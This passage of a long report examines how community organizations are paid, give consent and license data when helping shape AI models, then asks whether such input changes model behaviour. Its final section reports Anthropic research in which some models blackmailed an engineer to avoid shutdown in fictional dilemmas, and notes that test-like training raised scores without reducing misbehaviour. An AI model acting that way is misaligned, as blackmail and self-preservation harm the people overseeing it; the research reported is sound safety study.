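Hourly pay varies widely, even among projects that ask for similar work. The table converts payments to hourly rates where the length of the task is known.

| Who gave their time | Payment | Approximate hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| STELA participants | $150 for two hours | $75 |
| Researchers interviewed by Kim and colleagues | $50 gift card for one hour | $50 |
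| Snohomish County assembly members | $500 for about 40 hours | $12.50 |
| Samiksha workers writing or translating questions | 10 rupees per task | Depends on speed |
| Samiksha workers judging answers | 20 rupees per task | Depends on speed |
| Organizations interviewed for Samiksha | Nothing | $0 |

STELA paid a generous rate, but its sessions were short, so paying all 44 participants cost only $6,600. In Snohomish County, the hourly equivalent was below Washington State's 2026 minimum wage of $17.13. The assembly was voluntary and organizers provided childcare, so the payment was more like a contribution towards expenses than a wage. Other assemblies pay more. According to *what is a citizens assembly*, a page for prospective delegates in Maine, the state's assembly on education offers $750 for two and a half days, or about $37.50 an hour assuming eight-hour days.

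In Samiksha's pilot, each worker wrote about 54 questions and translated about 52 more, earning roughly 1,060 rupees, or $12. Judging answers paid better per task and probably made up most of the wages. Three models each answered the 810 questions, producing 2,430 answers to rate and 2,430 pairs to compare. If workers judged each answer and each pair once, the judging cost 97,200 rupees, or about $1,100.

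Workers earned 10 rupees a question, so their hourly pay depended on how quickly they worked. Bali, in *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*, puts Karya's pay at 20 times the minimum wage. India's national floor wage was 178 rupees a day in 2025, or about 22 rupees an hour, although many states set higher minimums. To earn 20 times the national floor, about 445 rupees ($5) an hour, a worker would have to write a question every 81 seconds. This seems too fast for people who were new to inventing questions and often had to revise them. A worker who took five minutes per question would earn 120 rupees an hour, which is still more than five times the national floor.

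Hamna and colleagues describe Karya's pay more cautiously, as substantially above the minimum wage, and their piece rates fit that description more easily. A developer who wants to guarantee an hourly wage should time the task before setting the piece rate. Otherwise, careful workers, whose answers are probably worth more, will earn less per hour than people who rush.

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) offers a more consistent approach in its official guidance for health research. It suggests paying members of the public who advise on studies, for example, £25 for about an hour or £150 for a full day. Six days at that rate would be £900, well over twice what Snohomish residents received. The NIHR also warns that payments can affect a person's welfare benefits. Someone could lose more in benefits than a developer pays them, so the developer should help people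 get advice before they accept the money, and let them decline it.

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a large funder of medical research in the United States, has published a framework for paying patients, carers and the organizations that represent them for helping to run studies. PCORI asks for fair compensation but lets each project set the rate. A developer that followed the framework would have to budget for a community organization's time from the start, which Samiksha did not do.

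### Should organizations work for nothing?

One objection to unpaid help is that an AI company, or its research partner, gets something valuable from a charity that has less money. The charity's donors then pay part of the cost of improving a commercial product. Lin and colleagues call for organizations to be paid properly for their expertise and leadership as well as their data.

One argument for not paying the organizations is that they benefit too. Most of the organizations in Samiksha's pilot already ran health chatbots, so a better test in Indian languages could help them choose a model. They also gave only a little time, and charities often give evidence to governments and journalists for free to influence them. This is a reasonable defence of a few unpaid interviews, especially if anyone can use the result. It is much weaker if the developer keeps the result to itself or asks an organization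 to recruit people and host sessions.

Expecting organizations to contribute for free also favours the better-funded ones, whose leaders may know less about the worst-off people. A national charity can spare a director for an afternoon, but a tenants' group run by volunteers may not be able to spare anyone.

Paying for short consultations costs little. At STELA's hourly rate, five one-hour interviews would have cost $375. Hamna and colleagues wrote that they would pay organizations when the project expanded, but the partners did not pay them for the interviews in the larger version. Paying from the first interview would have avoided a promise that depended on a later budget.

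### What payment can distort

Pay can also be too high. Research ethics committees call an offer an "undue inducement" if it is so attractive that people ignore the risks of accepting it. A farmworker who is owed three weeks' wages may find $150 hard to refuse, even if the employer could find out who attended.

To test whether payment makes people overlook risks, Scott Halpern and colleagues (2021) offered different amounts to people invited to join two real clinical trials. In one, on quitting smoking, about 22% agreed to join with no payment and 47% with $500. In the other, payment made no clear difference to how many joined. The researchers found no evidence in either trial that the money had this effect, or that it persuaded mainly the poor. Trained staff explained the risks in these medical trials, so the result may not hold for a values-gathering session where nobody has considered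 what an employer might do.

Cutting the pay is a poor way to protect participants. A farmworker would run the same risk for less money, and those who most needed cash would still come. It is better to reduce the risk itself, for example by meeting away from the farm and not recording names. The developer can also pay people at the start and tell them they may leave whenever they like, so that nobody has to stay or give agreeable answers to get the money.

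Generous pay can also cause trouble within an organization. If a parish has 20 places that each pay $150, and 60 members want them, whoever draws up the list decides who gets the $3,000. That person may choose friends, or people who won't embarrass the parish. Drawing names at random from the interested members would remove most of this power and take a few minutes.

If the developer sends all the money to the organization, its leaders might keep some of it, as local officials did with the Ugandan school grants, or spend it on something they consider more urgent, such as office rent. Paying participants directly prevents this, and telling them the agreed amount beforehand makes any shortfall easy to notice.

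But the developer cannot always pay participants directly. Direct payment may require a bank account, a phone or a legal name, and a worker without immigration papers may prefer cash from a priest to a transfer from a technology company. In that case, the organization can pay the participants and keep their money separate from its own fee. An outsider can then ask a few participants what they received, without the developer learning their names.

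Even when every payment arrives, an organization funded by a developer can become less willing to criticize that developer. Lin and colleagues found that funders' priorities influenced what organizations wanted from AI projects. Evidence from medicine is firmer. A Johns Hopkins team led by Caleb Alexander (2017) examined comments from 158 organizations on a proposed US guideline to limit opioid prescribing. Most supported it, but opposition was more common among those that received money from opioid manufacturers. The companies may have chosen to fund groups that already agreed with them, so the study does not prove that the money changed anyone's position. Either explanation is a problem for a developer, because the organizations it pays would be unusually friendly to it.

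One possible remedy is to put a third party between the payer and the organization. Five foundations paid for the Snohomish assembly, so no AI company decided whether its members received their $500. Several developers could similarly pay into a fund that an independent body distributes. Some outside influence remains, since foundations have their own priorities. The Greene Barrett article that praises the assembly had support from Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive had been one of the assembly's invited experts.

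A developer that pays directly can at least fix the fee in advance, pay it regardless of what the members say, publish the amount and give the organization a written right to criticize the product. How well these measures work will depend partly on the organization's size. The budget above allows $1,500 for each organization's time. A charity with an income of $500,000 a year could easily afford to lose that 0.3%, but the same fee is 15% of the income of a tenants' group that lives on $10,000. The groups that most need payment to take part would therefore also find it hardest to offend the company paying them, so an independent fund would help them most.

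## Who gives consent, and who owns the data?

Even when researchers pay people for their time, they still need to settle what a developer may do with the answers, usually with a consent form that each participant reads and signs. The form works less well when a community organization is involved, because the organization also knows things about people who never signed, and because many of its members depend on it.

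### What a signature leaves out

A farmworker who describes three weeks of unpaid wages also reveals something about everyone else on the farm. If the worker mentions that half the crew has no immigration papers, the disclosure puts coworkers at risk, though only the worker signed a consent form. Shedlock, interviewed in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, similarly says that information about Māori families and tribes is "inherently collective" because many people hold it at any one time.

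A company can also draw conclusions about people who took no part. Suppose 18 of 20 randomly chosen members of a congregation say they would refuse a certain medical treatment. An insurer that saw this result could assume the same of any other member and would probably be right about nine times in ten, even for members who had declined to join the study. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points to such inferences as a limit of individual data rights.

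Nobody can list every later use of the data when participants sign, either. From 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, believing it was for a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. Arizona State University settled the dispute in 2010, paying 41 members a total of $700,000 and returning the blood. An AI developer could avoid such a dispute with a form that permits any use "to improve AI systems", but participants who signed it would learn almost nothing about how their data would be used.

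People may also find it hard to refuse an organization they need. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, answers text messages from people in distress. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared anonymized conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity pointed out that users had accepted its terms of service, but someone thinking about suicide is unlikely to study the terms or look for another helpline if they object to them. The charity ended the arrangement within days.

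A farmworker whose wage claim is being handled by a union has a similar reason to say yes. The union can reduce the pressure by having an outsider ask for consent and not tell the caseworkers who refused.

### Consent for Samiksha's chatbot logs

Readers can usually learn little about consent that an organization obtained, as Samiksha's health pilot shows. Two organizations shared their chatbot users' questions "with informed user consent", according to Hamna and colleagues, and the researchers removed personal details before workers translated the questions.

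The main text does not explain what the users had agreed to. They might have only allowed the organization to keep their messages, or might have known that researchers from Microsoft and two other bodies would read them and use them to build a test. The difference matters most for questions about contraception or tuberculosis, which someone may have asked a chatbot because they did not want to tell another person.

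*ASHABot* (2024) describes in more detail how another health chatbot obtained consent. Khushi Baby, one of the five organizations in the Samiksha pilot, helped run it for community health workers in Rajasthan, India, in 2024. The organizers added the workers' phone numbers to a database, and the chatbot then sent each worker a welcome message with a "Yes" option that served as consent. The researchers did not show the conversations to the workers' supervisors. Nothing indicates that Samiksha's logs came from this chatbot.

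Keeping the logs from supervisors protects a health worker who asks a basic question. It gives less protection to the patient the question is about, who never saw the welcome message. Removing names helps, but in a small village a rare complication of pregnancy can identify a woman even without her name. An organization that wants to pass on the logs could send users a second message that names the recipient and the purpose, and share only the questions of those who agree.

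### Permission from the group

Group consent is permission from a community's recognized body, in addition to each participant's consent. In 2010, an international team published genetic data from four San men in Namibia. The men had agreed to take part, but San leaders objected that nobody had consulted their organizations about research that concerned all San. In 2017, San groups in South Africa issued a code of ethics under which researchers should follow the community's approval process.

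The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out what an Indigenous people can expect from those who use its data. The letters stand for:

- *Collective benefit*: the people should gain from the use of data about them.
- *Authority to control*: they have a right to govern those data.
- *Responsibility*: users must show how their work supports the people.
- *Ethics*: the people's rights and well-being come first at every stage.

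The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the CARE principles to accompany the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A company can still use a dataset that meets all four FAIR criteria to build a product that harms the people who supplied the data.

The Māori data sovereignty principles reproduced in *Respectful Handling of Data* call for free, prior and informed consent, and for stronger governance to compensate where consent is less defined. Applied to AI, this would mean that the less participants can know about later uses when they sign, the more say their community should have when those uses come up.

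But group consent lets leaders agree without consulting their members. A church council could hand over notes of a meeting at which members talked about divorce or loss of faith, and the members whom the leaders already overlook would have the most to lose. Secrecy makes this worse, because a leader who has signed a nondisclosure agreement, as many guests at Anthropic's religious consultations did, cannot tell members what they would be agreeing to.

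Leaders can also refuse consent that some of their members would give. Someone who has left a strict congregation may want a chatbot to help others leave, and the congregation's elders should not be able to veto that person's opinion. Māori tribes have long-standing authorities, but many other groups, such as farmworkers, have no recognized body that can consent for all their members.

A developer can limit both dangers by asking the group's permission only for what it holds in common, such as its archive, its name and its meeting records, and letting each member decide about their own words. The developer needs both permissions for anything that belongs to both the group and a member, such as a named member's remarks at a closed meeting.

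Members can also help write the terms for reusing their data. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes a worksheet for people in disability communities drafting a licence for their own images or data. They write down the values that should guide reuse, then tick the uses they would allow. The worksheet recommends a Creative Commons licence, partly because Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, already recognizes it.

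### A congregation and an AI company under EU law

Suppose 40 members of a congregation in Ireland discuss how a chatbot should talk to someone who is dying. The congregation writes down each member's name and answers, and an AI company asks for the records.

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveal a person's religious beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The attendance list already reveals the members' religion, so the whole file is sensitive, including answers that concern only the chatbot's tone.

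The congregation can probably keep the file itself. One exception allows non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim to process data about their members, former members and regular contacts, as part of their legitimate activities and with appropriate safeguards. The exception would not cover a visitor who came once for the free lunch, so the congregation would need that person's explicit consent.

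This exception does not allow the congregation to send the file to the company without the consent of the people concerned. The company cannot use the exception either, since it is not a religious non-profit, so it would normally need each member's explicit consent. Group consent, such as a vote of the church council, can add a safeguard under EU law but cannot replace individual consent.

Consent is valid only if it is specific, informed and freely given. A good consent form would name the company and let members agree separately to the use of their data for testing a model and for training one. Members must be able to refuse without losing anything, and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

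The members' consent forms do not cover anyone else. If a member says that her brother left the church when he came out as gay, the notes reveal his sexual orientation and something about his beliefs. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information counts as sensitive even if it reveals such things only indirectly, as the name of an official's partner can. The congregation should delete the remark before sending anything.

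The simplest solution is to send the company no personal data. If the congregation reports only that 31 of the 40 members want a chatbot to ask about a person's faith before mentioning God, and nobody can work out who said what, the GDPR does not apply to the report. Replacing names with codes is less certain to take the data outside the GDPR. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on an EU agency that had coded people's comments before sending them to a consulting firm. It held that coded comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically tell who wrote them. The agency, which could tell, still had to inform people beforehand who would receive their comments.

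A trade union could use the same exception as the congregation. A legal-aid or health charity usually could not, because it has none of the four aims. It would need explicit consent or another exception before recording a client's political or religious views.

The European Commission proposed a change to these rules in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus package would add an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found, or at least keep it out of the system's answers if removal took disproportionate effort. This exception would fit poorly where a company deliberately asks a congregation for its members' religious views, rather than coming across such views in a huge collection of web pages. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states,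 so a congregation should check the current text before relying on it.

### Withdrawing from a dataset and from a model

A participant can easily withdraw from a dataset if the organization has kept a list that links people to their records. The organization looks up the participant's code and deletes the matching rows. Removing those rows from copies that others have already downloaded is harder.

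Withdrawing from a trained model is much harder. Each training example slightly adjusts the same billions of numbers, so no single part of the model contains one person's contribution. To remove the influence of a participant who compared answers, the developer would have to delete the comparisons, train a new reward model without them, and then retrain the language model, which no developer is likely to do for one person.

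In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. With ten equal parts, removing one person's data means retraining on only a tenth of the data. But developers generally train a large chatbot as one model. Other methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but researchers have repeatedly recovered material that these methods appeared to remove.

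Legal remedies are limited. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, wrote in December 2024 that regulators may order a company to delete a model if its training was unlawful from the start. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models in 2021 that it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

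A consent form should therefore give a date until which participants can withdraw completely. After that date, the developer promises only to leave their data out of future training. This promise matters because companies replace their models often, but it matters less if the developer trains the new model on the old one's answers, as Anthropic does with material that Claude models generate from the constitution.

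### Te Hiku Media: guardians of Māori recordings

A developer needs consent to use the data at all, and whoever owns the data can set conditions, charge for access and refuse later requests. Most of the well-developed arrangements for consent and ownership cover speech and language data, and the best known covers the Māori recordings mentioned earlier.

Te Hiku Media is a charitable radio and technology organization that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It asked the local tribes for permission before putting its archive of older speakers online. To gather the 2018 recordings for training speech recognition, it contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that the group with the most recordings would win $5,000. About 2,500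 people read sentences aloud for the project. One contributor recalled Te Hiku promising that "you still own your audio".

Te Hiku describes itself as a *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings. In its account, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku explains that it will not release the data openly, that it judges requests by Māori custom, and that any benefit goes back to the source of the data. It wrote a Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence to put these principles into practice.

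The licence has several versions. Anyone who wants to use Te Hiku's language tools in their own software must sign a binding agreement. According to Kukutai, it prohibits uses such as surveillance, tracking and mining Māori data. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who run their own recordings through these tools remain the recordings' guardians and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its service. Under the terms for Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media instead becomes the guardian of what users share and may train its own models on it, for purposes that fit the licence and help the language.

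Te Hiku has also accepted conditions from others. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, agreed to supply old broadcasts for developing language tools. According to RNZ (2024), the agreement bars anyone from profiting from access to the recordings or reusing them in ways the parties have not agreed to, and it includes a review of how well the tools handle dialects. A union could ask for similar conditions, such as a chance to check whether a chatbot's advice to farmworkers had improved.

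Enforcement is the weak point. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that no other organization had used the licence and that it was unclear whether a court would enforce it. However, a New Zealand government lab made it the default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Kukutai notes that the country's Privacy Act does not recognize collective privacy, and concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse. The most practical defence is for communities to keep the data themselves. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a plan for a Māori-run network where Māori organizations can store their data.

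### Howard University and Google

Google paid for the data collected in Project Elevate Black Voices, but Howard University owns it. Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, worked with Google to collect 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states, because speech recognition often makes more mistakes with this dialect. When Howard announced the dataset in June 2025, it said it would keep ownership and control licensing, and that Google could use the recordings to improve its own products. Howard planned to make the data available to other historically Black institutions first.

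Google got to use the recordings as it wanted, so owning them mainly lets Howard University control who else can use them. That control can still prevent harm, for example if Howard refuses them to a company that wants to identify Black callers by their voices. Howard has its own lawyers, so it is much better placed to negotiate such terms than a tenants' group, but it has no mandate from Black Americans generally.

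### Two African licences

Lelapa AI, a South African company, and its partners designed the Esethu framework so that income from a dataset would fund its growth. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, tried it on recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language with about eight million native speakers. Anyone may use the recordings for non-commercial research. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, but the licence waives the fee for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered on the continent, or if its largest shareholding is African. The contract requires all proceeds to go towards more recordings in isiXhosa or another African language.

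The first dataset is small, with ten hours of speech from eight speakers, whom the project found through existing contractor networks and an online form. The framework is meant to leave ownership with the language community, but the published contract extracts cover an agreement between two parties and mention no body chosen by isiXhosa speakers. The speakers were paid, and future speakers may be too, but neither group has a vote on who gets a licence.

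The growth forecast is doubtful. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original cost and rises by 20% each quarter. At the original cost per hour, a year's revenue would buy only about 1.6 hours (0.3 × [1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728]). Even if revenue also rose in proportion to the dataset's size, the dataset would stay below 12 hours. A community should not count on licence fees to pay for a project like this.

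The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which inspired Esethu, sets terms according to the user's country. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, argues that standard licences impose the same terms on everyone and ignore local customs of sharing. Under Nwulite Obodo, users in Africa and other developing countries may copy and adapt the data if they credit the source and share their versions on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the data provider chooses, such as money, computing power, training or a role in the project. The licence allows commercial use.

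Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a group that works on open data governance, analysed the licence for the Mozilla Foundation in *noodl. An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026). The analysis found only one dataset using it, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million Kenyans speak. People who had helped create the collection chose the licence in workshops, which is a stronger form of group consent than a leader's signature. However, *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of specialist terms in South African languages, also uses the licence.

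Tarkowski identifies two main weaknesses. First, the provider has to discover a breach and then act on it, perhaps against a company on another continent. Second, the licence counts a country as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income. When Tarkowski wrote in April 2026, this meant that Chinese AI companies owed nothing, while a small charity in Portugal would owe something. A change in the World Bank's classification would also change a company's obligations, even if the licence stayed the same.

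### Mozilla Data Collective and the five arrangements compared

The Mozilla Data Collective is a website where data providers share datasets. A provider keeps ownership, chooses a licence and can restrict access or charge for it. The site hosts the Dholuo recordings and could also host records of people's values. The Collective Intelligence Project has a page there, but the page lists no datasets.

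| Arrangement | Holder of the data | Permitted users | Money and benefits | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku, as guardian | Those whose purposes fit Māori custom and values | Benefits return to the source of the data | Binding agreement, loss of access |
| Project Elevate Black Voices | Howard University, as owner | Google, plus institutions that Howard approves | Google improves its products; Howard controls licensing | Howard's licence terms |
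| Esethu | The curators, as stewards | Researchers and African companies free; other companies for a fee | Speakers earn a fee; proceeds fund more recordings | Licence and commercial contract |
| Nwulite Obodo | The data provider | Anyone, but users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit | The provider chooses the benefit | Licence, if the provider discovers the breach |
| Mozilla Data Collective | The provider, with Mozilla as host | Those who accept the provider's terms | The provider may charge | The provider's licence and control of access |

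### Do these arrangements suit votes, rankings and principles?

A copyright licence protects people's values only weakly. Copyright covers a recording or a long text, but generally not a fact, such as 31 people having agreed with a statement. It does not cover ideas, so once a developer publishes a rule that a chatbot should describe confidential options first, any other company can adopt it. An organization that wants to control votes or rankings therefore needs a signed contract with each recipient, as Te Hiku requires for its tools.

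Charging for access also makes less sense for values than for speech recordings. A speech company saves money by using a community's recordings, and the speakers can reasonably ask for a share. Farmworkers who tell a developer what a chatbot should say about unpaid wages usually want every chatbot to say it. A fee would make that less likely, although the farmworkers should still be paid for their time.

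Te Hiku's ban on surveillance matters more for data about values than for speech data. A file showing which members of a congregation doubt its teaching could help someone pressure them, and a political campaign could use records of how union members voted to target them with advertising. An organization can publish the agreed principles and keep individual votes private.

That separation also makes withdrawal easier. In the method Anthropic used for its public constitution, suppose 50 members of the smaller opinion group voted on a statement and 43 (86%) agreed, as did 86% of the other group. If one supporter in the smaller group withdraws, its support falls to 42 of 49 (85.7%) and the statement's score falls from 0.740 to 0.737, still above the cut-off of 0.723. The organizers can delete the person's vote without changing the constitution or the model. They would need to recheck only statements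 very close to the cut-off.

With values, people also need protection against false claims of support. A company that has consulted ten Sikhs might announce that Sikhs helped to write its rules. Under Creative Commons licences, permission to use a work does not imply endorsement. A contract about values could go further and require the company to get the organization's approval before using its name. Kukutai describes digital labels that Indigenous communities attach to research data, including one that indicates the community has set conditions for consent. A similar label on a principle could record who agreed to it, when and for what purpose. The date matters because people change their minds, whereas a good recording of a language remains useful for decades.

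A community organization that builds an evaluation set may not need to hand over any data. A union could keep its test questions, ask a developer for access to a new model and send back only the scores and a few examples. This would keep the questions out of training data, where they would make later scores meaningless. The union would also have something to offer each time a new model came out, but it would have to find staff to run the tests.

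### Do restrictive licences keep communities out?

Supporters of open data object that strict licences hurt the people they are supposed to protect. A large developer can get most of its data without negotiating, and may skip a small dataset with unusual terms. Its model then remains poor at the community's language, and people use it anyway because it is on their phones. Rajab and colleagues mention a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in a dialect of Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola. The project never released them because no suitable African licence existed, so neither local nor foreign companies have benefited from them.

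*Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, uses an ordinary open licence for the sake of openness, though the paper acknowledges that such licences have shortcomings for African languages. Te Hiku's leaders accept part of the objection too. They expect to need large technology companies eventually if Māori is to work on every phone, and they wrote their licence partly to prepare for negotiating with them.

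Defenders of the licences reply that equal terms favour whoever has the most computers and money. Tarkowski describes how a large company can combine an open African dataset with its own data and release a product before local developers have raised the money to start. The community then gets a better product but no local industry, and no influence over how the product develops. Defenders also point out that under most of these licences companies can still use the data, but must first get in touch and offer something in return.

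That reply works better when the developer needs the data. Few other sources exist for hundreds of hours of spoken Māori, so Te Hiku can bargain. A charity that has collected 40 opinions about chatbots has far less leverage, because a developer can ask people on Prolific or rely on its own staff, even if the answers are worse. A community with speech recordings may therefore reasonably hold out for better terms, but a small organization that gathers values will usually do better to let developers use its conclusions freely and set conditions only on the records that could identify or harm its members.

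## Does the input change the model?

Public input has changed at least one experimental model and the written rules for some widely used ones. But nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that advice from a community organization changed how a widely used chatbot behaves. The advice can get lost at several points between the meeting where it is given and the finished model.

Members of the workers' cooperative mostly agreed that a chatbot should describe the confidential options first and leave the decision to the worker. Before this view can change the model, someone has to turn their discussion into a proposal, and the developer has to combine it with what other groups want and decide whether to accept the result. Even if the developer accepts it, training may fail to make the model follow the new rule, and a later model may drop it.

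### Turning opinions into proposals

OpenAI has described this step in unusual detail for its 2025 survey on the Model Spec. Roughly 1,000 participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without having to read the Model Spec. The researchers then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the rankings. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

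The 80% figure may exaggerate how much participants agreed with the Model Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model that did the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences. It could have favoured an answer because people tend to like such answers, regardless of what the Model Spec says.

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model read the rankings and explanations, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher cannot read the explanations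 of a million people.

OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. A community organization could ask this more easily than a survey company, because its members will meet again anyway. The cooperative could read the proposed rule aloud at its next meeting and ask members what is wrong with it.

### Merging with other people's views

OpenAI's researchers focused on preferences that participants widely shared. This is a sensible way to choose rules for everyone, but it gives a small group little influence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants are farmworkers, and all of them support a rule that 40% of the other 950 support. The farmworkers' unanimous support raises the total only from 40% to 43% ([50 + 380] ÷ 1,000).

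Counting votes also treats what farmworkers know as just another preference. Other participants may oppose the rule only because they have never thought about workers who live in housing their employer owns. The organizers could explain these workers' situation and ask again, or write a rule that applies only to them. A narrow rule is easier to accept because it doesn't change the answers other users get.

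### The developer's veto

OpenAI's researchers sorted proposals into clarifications, which reworded passages that people could misread but kept the existing principle, and changes of principle, which altered the behavior set out in the Model Spec. Staff then reviewed the proposals against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits, such as whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

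One of the adopted changes reworded a passage about political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an outside summary of the research. OpenAI refused to let its models produce political content tailored to particular audiences and postponed a proposal to allow erotica for adults, according to *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update* from LLMBase, a website that summarizes AI news. LLMBase concludes that a company can more easily adopt public input that fits its existing values. The most easily adopted input therefore often changes the model least.

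OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants compared a few answers to one prompt at a time, and a single persuasive message looks harmless. They could not see what might happen if a campaign generated millions of such messages. A developer needs some power to reject proposals for reasons like this. But when the same company writes the rules, judges the risks and sells the product, outsiders need its reasons to tell a safety concern from a commercial one.

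The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and OpenAI says it is less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in response to public input. The cooperative's proposal has a better chance because it concerns only what a chatbot tells people by default.

### Obstacles inside companies

Most companies have not described their decisions in this much detail. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts about public participation. Most could name methods, but few had used them. When companies sought outside views, they usually asked specialists for feedback on a product.

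The interviewees described several obstacles. Participation was expensive, and many staff had never worked with community groups. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, and one interviewee thought that people who took it on were working against the direction of the rest of the company. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, since competitors could use it and critics could find fault with it.

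One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described colleagues treating a conversation with a few Black people as proof that the company was being fair. Groves and colleagues conclude that participants had no power to make decisions and little lasting effect on the companies.

The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023, before Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's survey, so they may understate what companies do now. But many interviewees were already interested in participation, and the researchers sent 47 personal invitations to get a small sample. Staff at the companies that didn't respond may have done even less.

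### What participants usually get to decide

Participants often have limited influence outside companies too. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research papers that described participatory AI projects and found that most projects only consulted people about their preferences. This is one of four levels of participation the paper distinguishes. At the other three, organizers include people in discussions of set options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process.

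| Feature of the project | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model itself, such as what it should optimize | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
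| Participants could reject the use of AI | 0 |

The zero in the last row partly results from how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. A project that dropped AI at its participants' request would probably not have appeared in a search for papers about designing AI systems. The other figures are harder to explain by how the papers were chosen. A farmworker who helps choose the wording of a button has taken part in an AI project without affecting the advice the system gives.

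The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Several wanted to give participants more power but lacked time or money. One admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of a person's time, and argued that this was better than nothing. That is true if participants know how little they can influence, but less so if the organizers later use their participation to claim that the community supports the system.

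### Training that does not take

Even if the developer adds the cooperative's rule to the model's constitution, the model may not follow it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, the company's models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system of the previous May, but there was still "significant room for growth".

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), examines why some training carries over to new situations and some does not. It builds on tests with fictional dilemmas, in which some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

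Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better and reduced the rate to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test.

Training on situations close to the test also made the test score a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere, because it improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits.

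A developer could make the same mistake with a community's test questions. If it trains a model on the union's questions about unpaid wages, the model may learn those answers and still give poor advice to a hotel cleaner who lives in staff housing. The union can check for this by keeping some questions secret and including workers in other jobs.

Training on a constitution gave more encouraging results. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In their experiments, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

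These results suggest that an organization should give a developer its members' reasons as well as their votes. An instruction such as "Describe the confidential options first" covers one kind of question, while a reason such as "A worker may lose a home along with a job, and only the worker can decide whether to take that risk" could also help a model advise the hotel cleaner. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiments tested whether a model would avoid serious wrongdoing, not whether it would follow one community's advice on a disputed question.

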